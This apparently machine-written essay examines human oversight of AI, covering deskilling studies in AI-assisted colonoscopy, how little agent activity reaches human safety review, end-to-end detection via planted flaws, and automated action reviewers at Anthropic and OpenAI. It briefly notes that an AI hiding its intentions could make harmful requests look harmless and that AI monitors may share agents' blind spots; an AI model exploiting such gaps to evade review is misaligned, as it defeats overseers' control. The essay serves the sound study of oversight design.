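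After the centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist, so doctors couldn't choose which patients to examine unaided. But the comparison with the earlier period was not randomised, and no group of doctors continued without AI to show what would have happened anyway. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired.

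Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, down from 28.4% when they had earlier worked without it, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. Trials have generally found that AI increases detection, so the patients or working conditions may have changed, though the three-point difference could also be due to chance.

In a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

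| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors performed significantly differently between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval extends to a fall of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors might also have improved with practice even without AI, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

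Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, although doctors' growing experience again makes the result hard to interpret.

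The evidence is too weak to assume that reviewers will lose skill, but such a loss could do enough harm to justify testing for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 78% to 72%, the lender would need about 810 decisions in each round of testing, or about 16 from each of 50 officers. It would need more if decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. The lender's test sessions could provide some of this practice.

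### Agents that act faster than people can read

AI agents can take many more actions than people could review. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues calculated that less than 0.01% of agent activity at leading AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' internal coding sessions reached this review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people review about 50.

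The calculation uses figures that the companies published voluntarily, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. The calculation also leaves out engineers who read an agent's code as part of their ordinary work. A small share isn't necessarily a failure, since good monitors might select the 50 records that matter most. It is more useful to measure how many problems the whole process catches.

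Pistillo and colleagues call this end-to-end detection. It accounts for activity that no monitor covers, problems that the monitors miss and problems that human reviewers miss. Suppose an evaluator plants 1,000 flaws across all of a company's agent activity. Monitors cover 95% of the activity and flag 90% of the flaws they see. An automated filter passes 60% of those flagged flaws to a person, who recognises 70% of them. If nobody finds any of the others, the process catches

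$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 \approx 36\%$$

An evaluator who planted flaws only among the records waiting for human review would report 70%. The weakest step may also be untested. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its steps for summarising flagged records and reviewing them by hand.

Reading a random sample of actions is not enough to find rare problems. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a person would have to read about 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Companies therefore also need to plant flaws to test whether the process catches them, and to track problems discovered later to learn what it missed.

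*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the discovery of defects by type of review. A company would randomly select some of an agent's outputs, such as code changes or data analyses, and record whether a person reviewed each one, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how severe they were and whether they were found during review, before release or after release. Comparing defect rates and time to discovery would show which kinds of review let the most problems through.

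The comparison can mislead if risky work gets more careful review. Suppose engineers glance at 800 routine changes and later find defects in 16 (2%), but fully review 200 risky changes and later find defects in 8 (4%). Full review would look worse even if it had prevented many defects. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning changes of similar risk to different kinds of review. Chan and colleagues add that later tests may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, so an absence of recorded defects may only mean nobody has found them.

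They also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, including on review. If agents produce three times as much code while people spend the same number of hours reviewing it, the review time per line falls by two-thirds.

### Automated checks and targeted human review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents weakens the oversight those agents depend on. Users must do their own task while approving actions, following a long plan and judging risks. Text appears faster than they can read it, and frequent requests cause approval fatigue. As the agent does more of the work, users get less practice at the task and know less about what is happening. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system automates, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

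Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine judge results, while users of an agent authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but argue that explanations still require attention from people who may be tired or out of practice. Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention, but the colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether there is a lasting loss of skill.

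An automated check can handle routine actions and save human attention for the decisions that need it. In Anthropic's test, people stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and an automated check stopped 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that people approved, and people stopped only 6 that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and the result covers only obviously dangerous commands. But the difference is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it. Anthropic also found that its users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but people seem to engage more with a whole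 plan than with a single command.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking permission. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected 7. The first agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

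In tests with artificial cases, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. But it never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an AI hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Pistillo and colleagues add that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check. High scores for the reviewing agent therefore don't establish that the system as a whole has a high detection rate.

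Automated checks could also use evidence that agents ignore. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers concluded that an independent judge reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures. But they didn't test such a judge, and an AI did the annotation. Because they studied only failed runs, they also couldn't tell how often a judge would raise false alarms.

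Overall, the evidence favours automated checks for routine actions and human review of plans, irreversible steps and unusual cases. Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues also support automated pre-checks and batch review of related actions.

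The main uncertainty is whether people who don't review routine steps will understand the important ones. A user who hears from an agent three times in 10,000 actions may know too little about its work to answer well. Companies could test this by randomly assigning some users to approve routine actions and others to rely on automated checks, then planting the same flaws in the plans both groups review.
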